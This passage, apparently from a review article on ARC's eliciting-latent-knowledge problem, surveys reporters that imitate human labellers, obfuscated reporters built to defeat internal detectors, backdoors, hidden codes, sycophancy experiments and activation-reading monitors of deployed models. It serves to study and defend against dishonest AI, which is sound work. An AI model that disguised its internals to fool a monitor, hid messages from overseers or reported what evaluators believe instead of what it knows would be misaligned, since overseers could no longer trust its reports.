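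The translator could match the faulty labels by including a list of exceptions. Picking out one label among a billion takes about 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. If the translator without the list is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, it stays shorter with up to 33 exceptions, and the 34th makes the simulator shorter. If people make one predictable mistake per million labels, the list needs 1,000 entries and takes 30,000 bits.

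Christiano and colleagues give one error in a billion as an example target for developers who want to collect a billion labels without a mistake. At that rate, a billion labels would contain one mistake on average, with only a 37% chance of none. But one exception takes only 30 bits to specify, so a few mistakes would do no harm if training already favoured the translator by a wide margin.

More data makes the problem worse at a fixed error rate, because the number of exceptions grows while the lengths of the two reporters stay the same. Similarly, the networks in the experiments by Marty and colleagues relied on the shape of the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched with more data to the dot patterns, which were harder to learn but predicted the labels better. The predictable mistakes of human labellers could likewise be a complicated regularity that becomes worth learning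 once there are enough examples.

Developers could therefore try to train the reporter on fewer labels. If 10,000 labels were enough, they could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. However, Christiano and colleagues expect an honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where the reporter is complex compared with the predictor.

They also suggest that developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is sure that some alternative is better, and could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. Developers could also search for the few labels that push the reporter most strongly towards simulation, then discard or recheck them. This search would require some situations in which the developers know that the two reporters disagree.

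Even if remedies for label errors worked, which some researchers regard as the main obstacle to honest answers, they would only make the two reporters score equally well in training again. Something else would still have to make training favour the honest one.

### Reusing the predictor's model of people

A human simulator could avoid much of its work by reusing the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together.

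This could change which reporter a complexity penalty favors. In the invented figures used earlier, if the predictor reasons about molecules, a self-contained human simulator has a complexity of 500 units and the translator has 200, so the penalty favors the translator. If reuse lowers the simulator's complexity to 100 units, the penalty favors the simulator. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that a pretrained network, meaning one already trained on other data, has some of the information a complex solution needs, so it can learn that solution from fewer examples.

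ARC nevertheless leaves reuse out of its main counterexamples. A method that stops the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people would not stop it from building its own, which might still be simpler than honest translation. A method that handles a model the reporter builds itself would probably handle a reused one too. The case where the reporter builds its own model is also easier to explain and requires fewer assumptions, because it applies even if the predictor has no model of people.

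These are good reasons for someone who wants a method that works in the worst case, but they do not show which failure is most likely in practice. Training seems more likely to produce a human simulator through reuse, because gradient descent would then only have to connect the reporter to an existing model of human reasoning, rather than build one from answers about diamonds.

A predictor is also most likely to contain a model of people in the cases that ARC considers the clearest failures, because a predictor that passes ARC's test for understanding a question can already forecast human answers.

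Reuse might also help the direct translator. To forecast what a robber will say about the diamond in their pack, the predictor has to connect its own representation of the diamond with the word "diamond". The direct translator could use the same connection. But Christiano and colleagues expect methods that exploit the people inside the predictor to lead back to the case where the predictor contains no people.

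### A human simulator in disguise

Some contest entrants tried to detect a human simulator by checking whether the reporter contains a model of how people reason. If it does, access to its workings should make it easier to predict people. The entrants proposed training a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activations, and penalising the reporter if this model does well. The second model could, for example, predict how people answer questions they are unsure about, since such questions are not in the reporter's training data. Another version measures how much one would have to alter the reporter to make it a good predictor of people.

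The Alignment Research Center replied with a human simulator that gives the same answers as before but has deliberately scrambled workings. Cryptographers study a strong form of such scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program into another that behaves identically. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient method can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Someone with a reporter scrambled this way can run it but can do little else with it.

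If the cryptographic assumptions hold, such a reporter exists and fits the labels as well as the original. It also avoids the new penalty, because its activations don't help the second model. Whether it has the best total score depends on how much the scrambling adds. In the invented figures, if scrambling adds 1,000 units to a self-contained simulator's 500, the total of 1,500 is worse than the translator's score for atoms (800) and better only than its score for fields (3,200), so the breaker needs a stranger predictor than before.

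This argument doesn't show that gradient descent would find the disguised reporter. An obfuscator starts with a readable program and rewrites it according to a recipe. Gradient descent has neither the program nor the recipe, and each of its steps has to improve the score. A partly built scrambled program would probably give useless answers, so it is hard to see what would guide training towards the finished one.

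In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of their own cryptographic construction. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce it, and find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in some informal sense.

Training could produce informal obfuscation more easily than cryptographic obfuscation, because every small change that makes the second model do worse lowers the penalty. Training could begin with a readable human simulator and gradually make it harder to read. The result would have to defeat only the detector used in training, whereas cryptographic obfuscation defeats every efficient method. The Alignment Research Center says simpler disguises would defeat each of the concrete proposals it received. The counterexample is therefore more believable with informal obfuscation than with cryptographic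 obfuscation.

The 2024 paper also shows how learnability limits what can be hidden in a model. It studies backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave on rare inputs. An attacker alters a function so that it gives a wrong answer on a randomly chosen input. A defender who can inspect the function then has to decide whether a given input is the one that was chosen.

The defender can succeed if an efficient method can learn functions of that kind from examples. The defender relearns the function from its answers on ordinary inputs, then checks whether the new version gives the same answer on the suspicious input. But if the function can be any program of reasonable size, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

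This gives the builder some hope, because if training can find only reporters from a class that is easy to learn, it may be unable to produce the cryptographic disguises. But relearning would not expose a human simulator. Its answers on ordinary inputs are the same as the original labels, so relearning from them would repeat the original training and might well produce another human simulator. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues raise a similar objection for the case that interests them most, an AI that has learned to cooperate only when it appears to be in training.

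They see more hope in using information about how the model was trained, since developers have access to the training data and the whole training process. Developers could save copies of the reporter at every stage. If training first built a readable simulator and disguised it later, an early copy might reveal the simulator.

### Training reporters in sequence

One contest proposal tries to give the builder a favourable starting point. Developers train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for versions of this proposal.

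Suppose the first predictor is so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions about it. If each new predictor requires 20 units of change to the translator, while switching to a human simulator would require 500, training keeps the translator at every step. After 160 steps its changes add up to 3,200 units, and an ordinary complexity penalty would have favoured the simulator long before. The Alignment Research Center connects the strategy to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because becoming dishonest would require a larger change.

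ARC's objection was that the predictor might acquire a second way of reasoning. The predictor can do this gradually by averaging both forecasts and giving the new one very little weight at first, but an honest reporter needs the whole new translator at once. Adding that translator might take 800 units, for example, and adding a human simulator only 500.

The old translator still works for whatever the predictor represents in the old way. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects this kind of training to produce a mixed reporter, which might translate or simulate depending on how the predictor stores the relevant knowledge.

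### Reporters that are honest on some inputs

Attempts to save computation can also produce mixed reporters. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, and a human simulator needs that footage to work out what people will believe. A direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to reach its answer, including the predictor's.

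A bad reporter can say that the diamond is safe as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that humans will believe it is. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, humans are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber has not stolen it yet. The reporter stops there and answers "yes". On inputs where it can establish the truth first, it answers honestly.

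If training penalizes only description length, there is less reason to expect a mixture, because a complete human simulator fits all the labels and adding a translator would only make the reporter longer. Mixing becomes more likely if translation saves time on some questions, or if earlier training has already produced the translator. The digit networks that Marty and colleagues trained also mixed two solutions, using both clues near the switching point.

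Under ARC's standard, a mixed reporter fails if it conceals a single theft that the predictor knows about. It may also be harder to catch than a pure human simulator. Developers could stage a theft that fools observers, see that the reporter describes it correctly, and wrongly conclude that the reporter will describe every other theft correctly.

A mixed reporter still contains an honest translator that developers might be able to recover. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if developers knew which shortcuts the reporter combined with translation, they could search for a translator that scores well together with those shortcuts, then leave the shortcuts out when they wanted honest answers. But the shortcuts depend on the predictor and the data, so developers would not know them in advance. The proposed solution is for people with AI assistance to do the reporter's training task themselves,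 learning the translator and the shortcuts as separate tools. Both would have to be in a form that people can use, which might take more resources than training an ordinary reporter.

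## What have experiments shown about which reporter training produces?

Experiments can test a breaker's story most directly by checking whether gradient descent reaches the bad reporter. A useful experiment trains a reporter on labels that are easy, limited or flawed, then tests it on questions where the honest answer differs from the one the labeller would give. Researchers have run several such experiments, mostly on small language models. Some reporters were largely honest, others imitated the source of their labels, and the result often depended on details that ARC's stories leave out.

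### Describing the evaluator to the model

Developers usually train a model on all their feedback as if it were equally good. Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, in which each training prompt begins with a description of the evaluator who will judge the answer. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope the model will answer as that evaluator would want.

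The experiment closest to ELK uses addition. A user adds two one-digit numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, has to reply that the user's answer is correct or incorrect. Training rewards the reply according to how suggestible the evaluator is, a quantity called s:

| User's answer | Reward for "incorrect" | Reward for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | s |
| Right | 0 | 1 or s, whichever is larger |

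During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage between 33% and 100%. At test time the prompt gave 0%. Harris and colleagues compared this method with training without labels and training on randomly shuffled labels, and ran each version nine times.

In their other experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 political prompts. Each answer came from one of four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and its label named that viewpoint. At test time the label described an unbiased evaluator, which the training data did not include. Another model judged whether the answers to 1,350 pairs of opposed prompts were even-handed.

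| Measure | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: correct replies | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| Addition: replies that accept a wrong answer | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Politics: even-handed pairs | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |

The first two rows add up to nearly 100%, so the second must be a share of all replies. Since about half of the users' answers were wrong, the model accepted about 95% of the wrong ones before training and about 43% after training with correct labels. The 43% is an average over nine runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and remained sycophantic in the other three.

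The runs without labels happen to reproduce the tie in ARC's baseline. When the user's answer is wrong, rejecting it earns 1 and accepting it earns s, which averages 1 over the training range. A model that always tells the truth and a model that accepts everything therefore earn the same average reward. The model accepted nearly every wrong answer before training and, with no difference in average reward to move it towards telling the truth, still did so afterwards.

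Correct labels break the tie because the model can detect when s is below 1. In those cases, which make up half of the training range, rejecting wrong answers scores better. The model could learn to reject wrong answers when the percentage is low and apply the same rule at 0%, without having to work out what an unfamiliar, better evaluator would want.

The political result has two weaknesses. Fine-tuning without labels lowered even-handedness by 32 points, and the labels prevented 15 points of that loss, so developers who wanted even-handed answers would have done better not to fine-tune the model. Harris and colleagues reply that the model that wasn't fine-tuned never saw the biased data, and they wanted to know how much a label could recover from such data. An unbiased viewpoint also lies between the four viewpoints in training, not beyond them, so the experiment provides little evidence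 about extrapolating to better evaluators.

### ARC's story about ever better evaluators

Contest entrants had proposed much the same idea for ELK. The Alignment Research Center describes a series of evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on, each more careful than the last or given more time to investigate, until their judgments are correct. Developers train the reporter on the judgments of H(1) to H(N) and hope that it will generalise to the truth.

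ARC's counterexample is a reporter that learns to simulate H(M), an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data but still fallible. If this is simpler and faster than direct translation, nothing in training favours a direct translator. The reporter then misses any tampering that H(M) would miss.

Developers could avoid this by tagging each answer with its evaluator's number, n. A reporter that always imitated H(M) would then do badly, because it would not reproduce the earlier evaluators' mistakes. Evaluation-conditioned training resembles this version, and ARC has a separate reply to it. The simplest way to do well for every n is probably to model how the data was produced, given n. Such a model will behave badly for values of n that the process could never have produced, or most likely produced by accident. If only five evaluators exist and the tag is 10,000, the model might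 treat the tag as a typing error and answer accordingly.

The addition experiment supports half of this reply. When Harris and colleagues varied the label at test time, the model accepted more wrong answers as the label described a more suggestible evaluator, so it had learned a mapping from labels to evaluators, as ARC expected. But the model still behaved well in most runs when the label was below 33%, although no training label was that low. A smooth numerical scale is a favourable case for extrapolation, and ARC had only said that bad behaviour seemed likely. Even so, the result shows that a label from outside the training range need not make the model behave badly.

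The experiment is not evidence against the story about H(M), because it could not have detected such a reporter. An evaluator with no suggestibility does the sum, so imitating this evaluator and telling the truth produce the same replies. Distinguishing them would require a mistake that all the evaluators share and no label mentions. Suppose every evaluator, however strict, believed that 7 + 8 = 16. A model that rejected 16 under the 0% label would be reporting what it knew, and a model that accepted it would be imitating a stricter evaluator. Harris and colleagues did not run such a test.

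They discuss whether a model would take an implausible label seriously. The model might use the label to work out which real evaluator is probably meant, or treat it as information in its own right. They expect some of the second, since a label only has to make the model more confident about something it was unsure of, but they remain uncertain. An ELK label would be harder to believe than "0% suggestible", because it would describe an evaluator who can see every hidden theft, and nobody who has labelled data can do that.

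### Do students copy their teachers' mistakes?

Burns and others (2023) studied flawed labels directly in work on weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, with the weak model standing in for the human and the strong model for the AI. According to Harris and colleagues, the strong models corrected some of the weak models' errors without seeing the true answers, but copied others.

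The students did not copy all of the teacher's predictable mistakes, which counts against a simple version of ARC's story. Copying those mistakes lowers the loss, so the students would have copied all of them if training always found the reporter with the lowest loss.

One explanation is that the correct answer was easier to learn than the teacher's version. Burns and others tested this by first training the student, without labels, on material related to the task. The student then recovered more of the true answers, which suggests that this training had made the relevant concept easier to learn than the teacher's misunderstanding. For ELK, this favours the builder when the predictor already represents the fact prominently.

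Harris and colleagues are less hopeful about errors that follow a simple pattern, such as sycophancy. Agreeing with the user is an easy rule to learn, and if evaluators reward it often enough, learning it reduces the loss a lot. Whether a reporter copies a mistake therefore seems to depend on how hard the mistake is to learn and how often it appears in the labels. The human simulator is one large pattern of this kind. These experiments do not show whether a reporter would tend to learn it, as with sycophancy, or not, as with the mistakes that students did not copy.

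### A diamond in a Python list

The baseline assumes error-free labels on easy cases, which calls for a different experiment. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets for this purpose in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, one of them modelled on the SmartVault. In that dataset, the vault is a Python list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond.

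In one example, the protector's code makes the vault report a high shine and print a diamond whatever it contains. The code also adds a rock as hard as a diamond. When the robber then removes the real diamond, all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements, so it plays the role of ARC's predictor. Developers then try to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond is in the vault. They have 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In the untrusted set, 40% of examples have positive measurements and a real diamond, and 10% have positive measurements and no diamond, but the developers do not know which are which.

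On the trusted examples, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are true in the same cases. A classifier that learned the second would correspond to the human simulator. Roger and colleagues score classifiers by the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. A perfect classifier would score 1. One that only predicted the measurements would score 0.5, the same as chance, because it would treat real and fake positives alike.

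The detection techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the maximum score. The classification was easy for a model trained on the true labels, so the difficulty was getting training to choose the right answer without them. This is close to what we should expect from ARC's baseline story, though the score can fall between the two extremes. That would indicate a classifier that catches some kinds of tampering and misses others.

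A classifier could score well by detecting tampering alone, without reporting the diamond's location, because the test set leaves out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. Roger and colleagues accept this because detecting either tampering or the diamond could remove an AI's incentive to tamper, but ARC's direct translator has to answer the question about the diamond itself.

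No AI did any tampering in the code examples either. The researchers wrote 105 templates for the robber's and protector's actions by hand, 29 easy and 76 hard, and made sure the easy ones could not fool the measurements. In another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI with a profit target describes its plan, which is sometimes to deceive the auditor, for example with a fake bank website. The stories stop before the AI carries out the plan, and GPT-4 also decided what an auditor would find and whether the company would really have the money.

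### Probes on models that give false answers

One objection to the diamond data is that nobody trained the model on the true answers, so it might not know them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* and built models that had learned both a true and a false way of answering. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, a result was labeled correct only if its first digit was one too high.

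The reporter was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at one layer. Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's questions and tested it on Bob's. On Alice's questions the correct answer is also the model's output, so the probe could learn to read either one, and only the test on Bob's questions shows which it learned.

In the hardest version of the test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues used the same kind of score as Roger and colleagues, in which 0.5 is chance. A probe that learned Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the true answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best of the seven methods scored 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. Unsupervised methods such as contrast-consistent search recovered the least,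 with the lowest result at 54%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

These results favour the builder, but they depended on which layer was probed. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth. Some probes on later layers, trained on the same labels by the same method, followed the model's output and repeated Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well on the training questions as the best layer's probe. This rule doesn't require the correct answers to Bob's questions.

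They also trained probes on Bob's false answers and applied them to Alice's questions. These probes again did not follow the model's output, which suggests they kept reporting Bob's version even where the model answered correctly. The model apparently represents both the truth and the mistake in every context, and the labels determine which one a probe finds. Training on consistently mistaken labels could therefore produce a consistently mistaken reporter, even on a model that represents the truth just as clearly.

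A linear probe is also a very restricted reporter. It can read off a quantity that the model has already computed, but it is too simple to perform an inference like the one in ARC's human simulator. This restriction is useful if the truth can be read off that simply, as it could here. In the worlds that ARC describes, a translator is far too complex to be a linear probe, so developers would have to allow a reporter large enough to simulate a human as well.

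The results also depended on the prompts. For one model, Mistral 7B, replacing a single question format with a mixture of ten or more lowered average recovery from 63% to 41%, mainly because the unsupervised methods stopped working. The best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

### Reporters that answer in words

ARC's reporter answers questions in human language, which a probe cannot do. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do it. An activation oracle receives activations from a target model together with a question, such as whether the text was positive in tone. The researchers insert each activation vector v at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt by changing the oracle's own activation h there to

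h + |h| × v / |v|

so that the inserted vector always has the same length as the activation it joins.

The training set had about a million examples, all with answers that are easy to obtain. Some were questions about instructions in the target's prompt, some were standard classification tasks, and the rest required the oracle to give the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the ordinary target model, then tested them on versions of the target that had learned something new.

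In one test, 20 models had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internal state. In another test, the target followed encoded instructions while concealing them, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The secret did not appear in readable form in the text, so a reporter that described only what a person could see would have had little evidence of it. In these cases, training on easy questions produced some ability to report what the target does not disclose.

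A test with invented people shows that the ability is limited. The target learned facts about 100 fictional characters, such as a favourite food, and could state over 80% of them when asked directly. Given the target's activations on a sentence with only the character's name, oracles for three open models recovered about 14%, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the knowledge may not be firmly encoded, since the targets did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. They also report that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little basis for doing so.

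A wrong guess of this kind fits neither of ARC's two reporters. The oracle might answer from its own general knowledge and ignore what it was given. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested related methods and found that their descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the target's. On a common benchmark, a system with no access to the target's internal state did well. In ELK, the important facts are those that only the predictor has, so a reporter that fills gaps with its own knowledge could perform well in testing but fail on questions about those facts.

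Later work has found planted secrets easier to read. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an activation oracle, which is a trained reporter, averaged 0.79 on secret words. A method that needs no training and only looks up similar activations in a stored collection scored 0.73, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler features, scored 0.51. Because the lookup did nearly as well as the oracle, the activations probably represent the secrets fairly directly, so that translating them into words is simple.

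As with the probes, the choice of layer matters, because an oracle that reads the wrong one may miss a secret that the target has. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested every layer of four target models and found that the secret word was readable only in a band of consecutive layers, in a different place for each model. In Gemma-2-9B the band ran from about a quarter to halfway through the network, and accuracy declined after that. In Qwen3.6-27B it ran from about layer 37 to layer 58.

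*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an obvious remedy, training the oracle on activations from models that keep secrets, can give it a blind spot for particular concepts instead of making it better at reading them. Of these results, this one comes closest to the failure that ARC fears, because training meant to improve a reporter taught it to leave something out. However, the oracle is not a human simulator, and developers who knew the secret could discover the gap by asking about it.

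### Training a reporter without labels

Developers can avoid the labeller's mistakes by training without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with two copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

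Nearly the same strategy came up in the ELK contest, where ARC objected that a reporter rewarded for helping a second AI could hide information in its wording. The objective used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not prevent this, since it does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Yet in tests on three Claude models, the descriptions read like plausible accounts of the activations and became more informative during training.

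Training here did not produce the reporter the breaker described, or at least not a pure version of it. Both copies start out with good English, so ordinary language is a code they already share, and inventing another would require coordinated changes in both. This is probably an important reason for the result, and it is missing from ARC's story. A hidden code could still exist alongside the readable meaning. It would be evidence of one if people rephrased a description without changing its meaning and the second copy could no longer reconstruct the activation well from it. More training, or a stronger reward for exact reconstruction, might also make such a code more useful.

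### The experimenters already know the answers

To score a reporter, someone has to know the right answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not use questions that defeat human experts, because they would have nothing to measure progress against. They followed an approach called sandwiching, in which the researchers know the truth but restrict the method to labels from less capable or less informed people. The other experiments on flawed or limited labels have a similar structure:

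| Experiment | Who stands in for the fallible human | How the researchers know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with suggestible evaluators | A reward formula | Arithmetic |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker model | Withheld correct labels |
| Diamond in a Python list | Three measurements | They run the code |
| Quirky models | A labeller limited to easy questions | Withheld correct labels |
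| Secret words | A reader who sees only the text | They planted the word |

The answers withheld in these experiments all use human concepts that the models learned from human text, such as a sum, a word or an object in a list. The experiments therefore lack the ontology mismatch at the centre of ARC's test case. In the invented figures for the complexity penalty, they correspond to the case where translation takes 50 units and simulating a human takes 500. ARC's story also predicts an honest reporter in that case, so finding one does not contradict it. The results do suggest that, for present models and familiar concepts, training can often produce an honest reporter.

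Researchers can also use the known answers to choose their method. Harris and colleagues used a test at s = 0.25, below the training range, to choose which version of the model to keep in each run. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported the one that did better on a separate validation set. Both are ordinary practice in machine learning, but developers facing a theft that nobody can detect could not make either choice this way, and would have to accept whichever version or question they happened to try.

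Audits of real models offer some evidence even when researchers don't know what the model believes. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody had planted this belief. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the autoencoders' descriptions indicated the belief in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned it in most of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, the best available substitute for knowing the truth. But agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they miss the same things, and "this is a test" is still a thought that people can easily recognise.

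Anthropic now runs monitors on its deployed models that are built on tools for translating internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

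## What must a formal counterexample specify, and what has been proved?

A proof that a training strategy fails requires a definition of everything in the breaker's story, but it doesn't require a trained network or withheld answers. One would have to prove roughly that there is a world, a predictor trained in that world and a question such that the strategy produces a reporter that answers A, although the predictor knows that another answer, A′, is better. Proving or refuting such a claim first requires defining eight things.

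| What needs a definition | In the SmartVault | What ARC's problem statement supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The vault, the robbers and the effects of each plan | Only a source of training data |
| What humans observe | Footage and actions | Nothing general |
| The predictor | The model that forecasts footage | An architecture, a loss and an optimiser, all left open |
| The possible reporters | Every setting of the added branch's parameters | The builder's choice |
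| The training data and objective | Labelled episodes and a question-answering loss | The builder's choice |
| The rule that picks a reporter | Gradient descent from a random start | The builder's choice |
| The measure of cost | Computing time or description length | "Similar" computation, without figures |
| Knowledge | What makes it true that the predictor knows the diamond is gone | Seven informal signs |

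The breaker chooses the first three items as part of the test case, and the builder must supply the next three. The players need shared definitions of cost and knowledge to agree on who has won.

### What ARC's problem statement fixes

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues start from the system that developers would build if they ignored honesty. It consists of an architecture, a loss function and an algorithm that searches for parameters with low loss. The builder supplies a modified training procedure and a modified architecture that can also answer a question in natural language after producing its usual outputs. The new system must meet ARC's limits on training resources and lost accuracy, and take about as long to run as the old one. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another.

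A second appendix makes the predictor more concrete. It uses a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that summarises a situation in a list of numbers, z. The pseudocode has three parts:

1. From the early footage and the actions, the model computes a probability distribution over z, which represents what it expects to happen.
2. After seeing the later footage as well, it computes a second distribution over z, which represents what it thinks did happen.
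3. From a value of z, it predicts the later footage.

Training penalises bad predictions and any difference between the two distributions. The reporter then reads a z drawn from the second distribution, and a human scores the reporter's answer.

The pseudocode contains a mistake that affects the reporter. It draws z from the first distribution when scoring a prediction of the later footage, so the second distribution isn't rewarded for using that footage and can avoid its penalty by copying the first. The reporter would then answer questions about what happened from a z that reflects only what the model predicted would happen. Drawing z from the second distribution, as the standard method does, fixes the mistake. The corrected code defines a predictor and a reporter, but it still doesn't define what the predictor knows.

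### Seven signs of knowledge

Suppose a system answers A to a question about some input, and A′ is the better answer. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would strongly suggest that the system knew this:

1. The question is plainly about a fact in the outside world, both for this input and in the relevant training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. The fact has observable effects, which humans roughly understand.
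4. The AI understands how humans use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases.
5. The fact matters to the AI's original task, so different outputs would have been best if the fact had been different.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and this correlation helps to cause the AI's low loss.
7. On this input, the AI's outputs get a much lower loss in the real world than they would in a world where A was the better answer, and the same feature is the reason.

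The sixth sign needs a definition of "feature". If any function of the predictor's state counts, the definition is too broad, because a long enough calculation from the footage and the actions might reveal a fact that the predictor never worked out. If only simple functions count, the definition excludes the complicated translations that ARC worries about.

Even in the hidden theft, the seventh sign does not apply to the question "Is the diamond in the room?" The predictor correctly forecasts footage of an undisturbed room, and its forecast would be just as accurate if the diamond were safe, because the footage would look the same. The sign does apply to "Has someone tampered with the camera?", because without tampering the footage would show an empty pedestal and the forecast would be wrong. A definition that required all seven signs would count the predictor as knowing about the tampering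 but not about the missing diamond.

This doesn't refute ARC's example, since Christiano and colleagues do not claim that all seven signs are necessary. They also allow that a case might show all seven without involving knowledge, and the builder could then argue against it. ARC expects to have made significant progress by the time people seriously disagree about whether an AI "really" knew something. ARC doesn't expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem, so anyone who wants to prove a counterexample now has to supply a definition and persuade others to accept it.

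### Causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues supply most of the missing definitions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables represent the agent's choices, and utility variables represent its rewards. The diagram gives probabilities for everything except the decisions. The agent's policy gives the probability of each choice for each possible observation.

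One of their examples is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. The chance variables include whether the code is correct (Y) and the evaluator's verdict (E). The AI sees a snippet of code and gives an answer (D), which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. Variables that the developers can see are called observable, and the rest are called latent. The reward can depend only on observable variables, so when Y is latent, the developers have to reward agreement with E instead.

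Developers can also change the environment, for example by including more buggy snippets. Friedl and colleagues call each version of the environment a distribution, and they define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every distribution. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible average reward on each of them. A training strategy combines a reward function, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that uses the data to turn a starting agent into a trained agent.

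The formalism has a single agent that holds the beliefs and gives the answers, rather than a separate predictor and reporter. It also describes agents only by their behaviour, without parameters or running times. Defining a penalty on complexity or computing time would require adding such details to the formalism.

### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of the variable. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, given its observations and its causal model of the world.

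Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, the referee will occasionally repeat a mistake in good faith. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, and overrules a correct report. Both referees are honest, but the first gives a false answer because of missing information and the second because of a mistaken model of the world.

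Under this definition, an agent that is 51% sure the diamond is safe answers honestly when it says "yes", even though a vault owner would want to know about the 49% chance that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one could read a question as a request for probabilities, which would require a different definition of honesty.

The definition replaces ARC's seven signs with probabilities in the agent's model, which raises the question of what model an AI has. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. It concerns an agent's regret, the average reward that the agent loses by not following the best policy. If regret is low across a wide range of changes to the environment, the agent must have learned an accurate causal model. They use this to show that honest and truthful answers coincide for sufficiently capable and well-informed agents:

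1. If the agent's regret is at most δ, each probability in its model differs from the true one by at most a constant times δ.
2. These errors add up across the variables that influence Y, but the agent's probability for Y is still within C × δ of the true one, for some constant C.
3. If the agent's observations settle the value of Y, the true probability of that value is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − C × δ.
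4. Once C × δ is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

If C were 20, for example, any regret below 0.025 would be low enough. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided that the best policy depends on the state of the world and that the agent's answers do not change the facts its reward depends on.

For such agents, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. Existing scoring rules give a forecaster with fixed goals a reason to report its real probabilities, provided that someone later learns the outcome. Friedl and colleagues explain that these rules do not solve ELK because training has to shape the agent's goals so that it stays honest when nobody rewards it, including on questions whose answers nobody else will learn.

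### A worked example

Invented numbers make the code example easy to calculate. Suppose the agent can distinguish three kinds of snippet, and the evaluator finds the obvious bugs but misses all the hidden ones.

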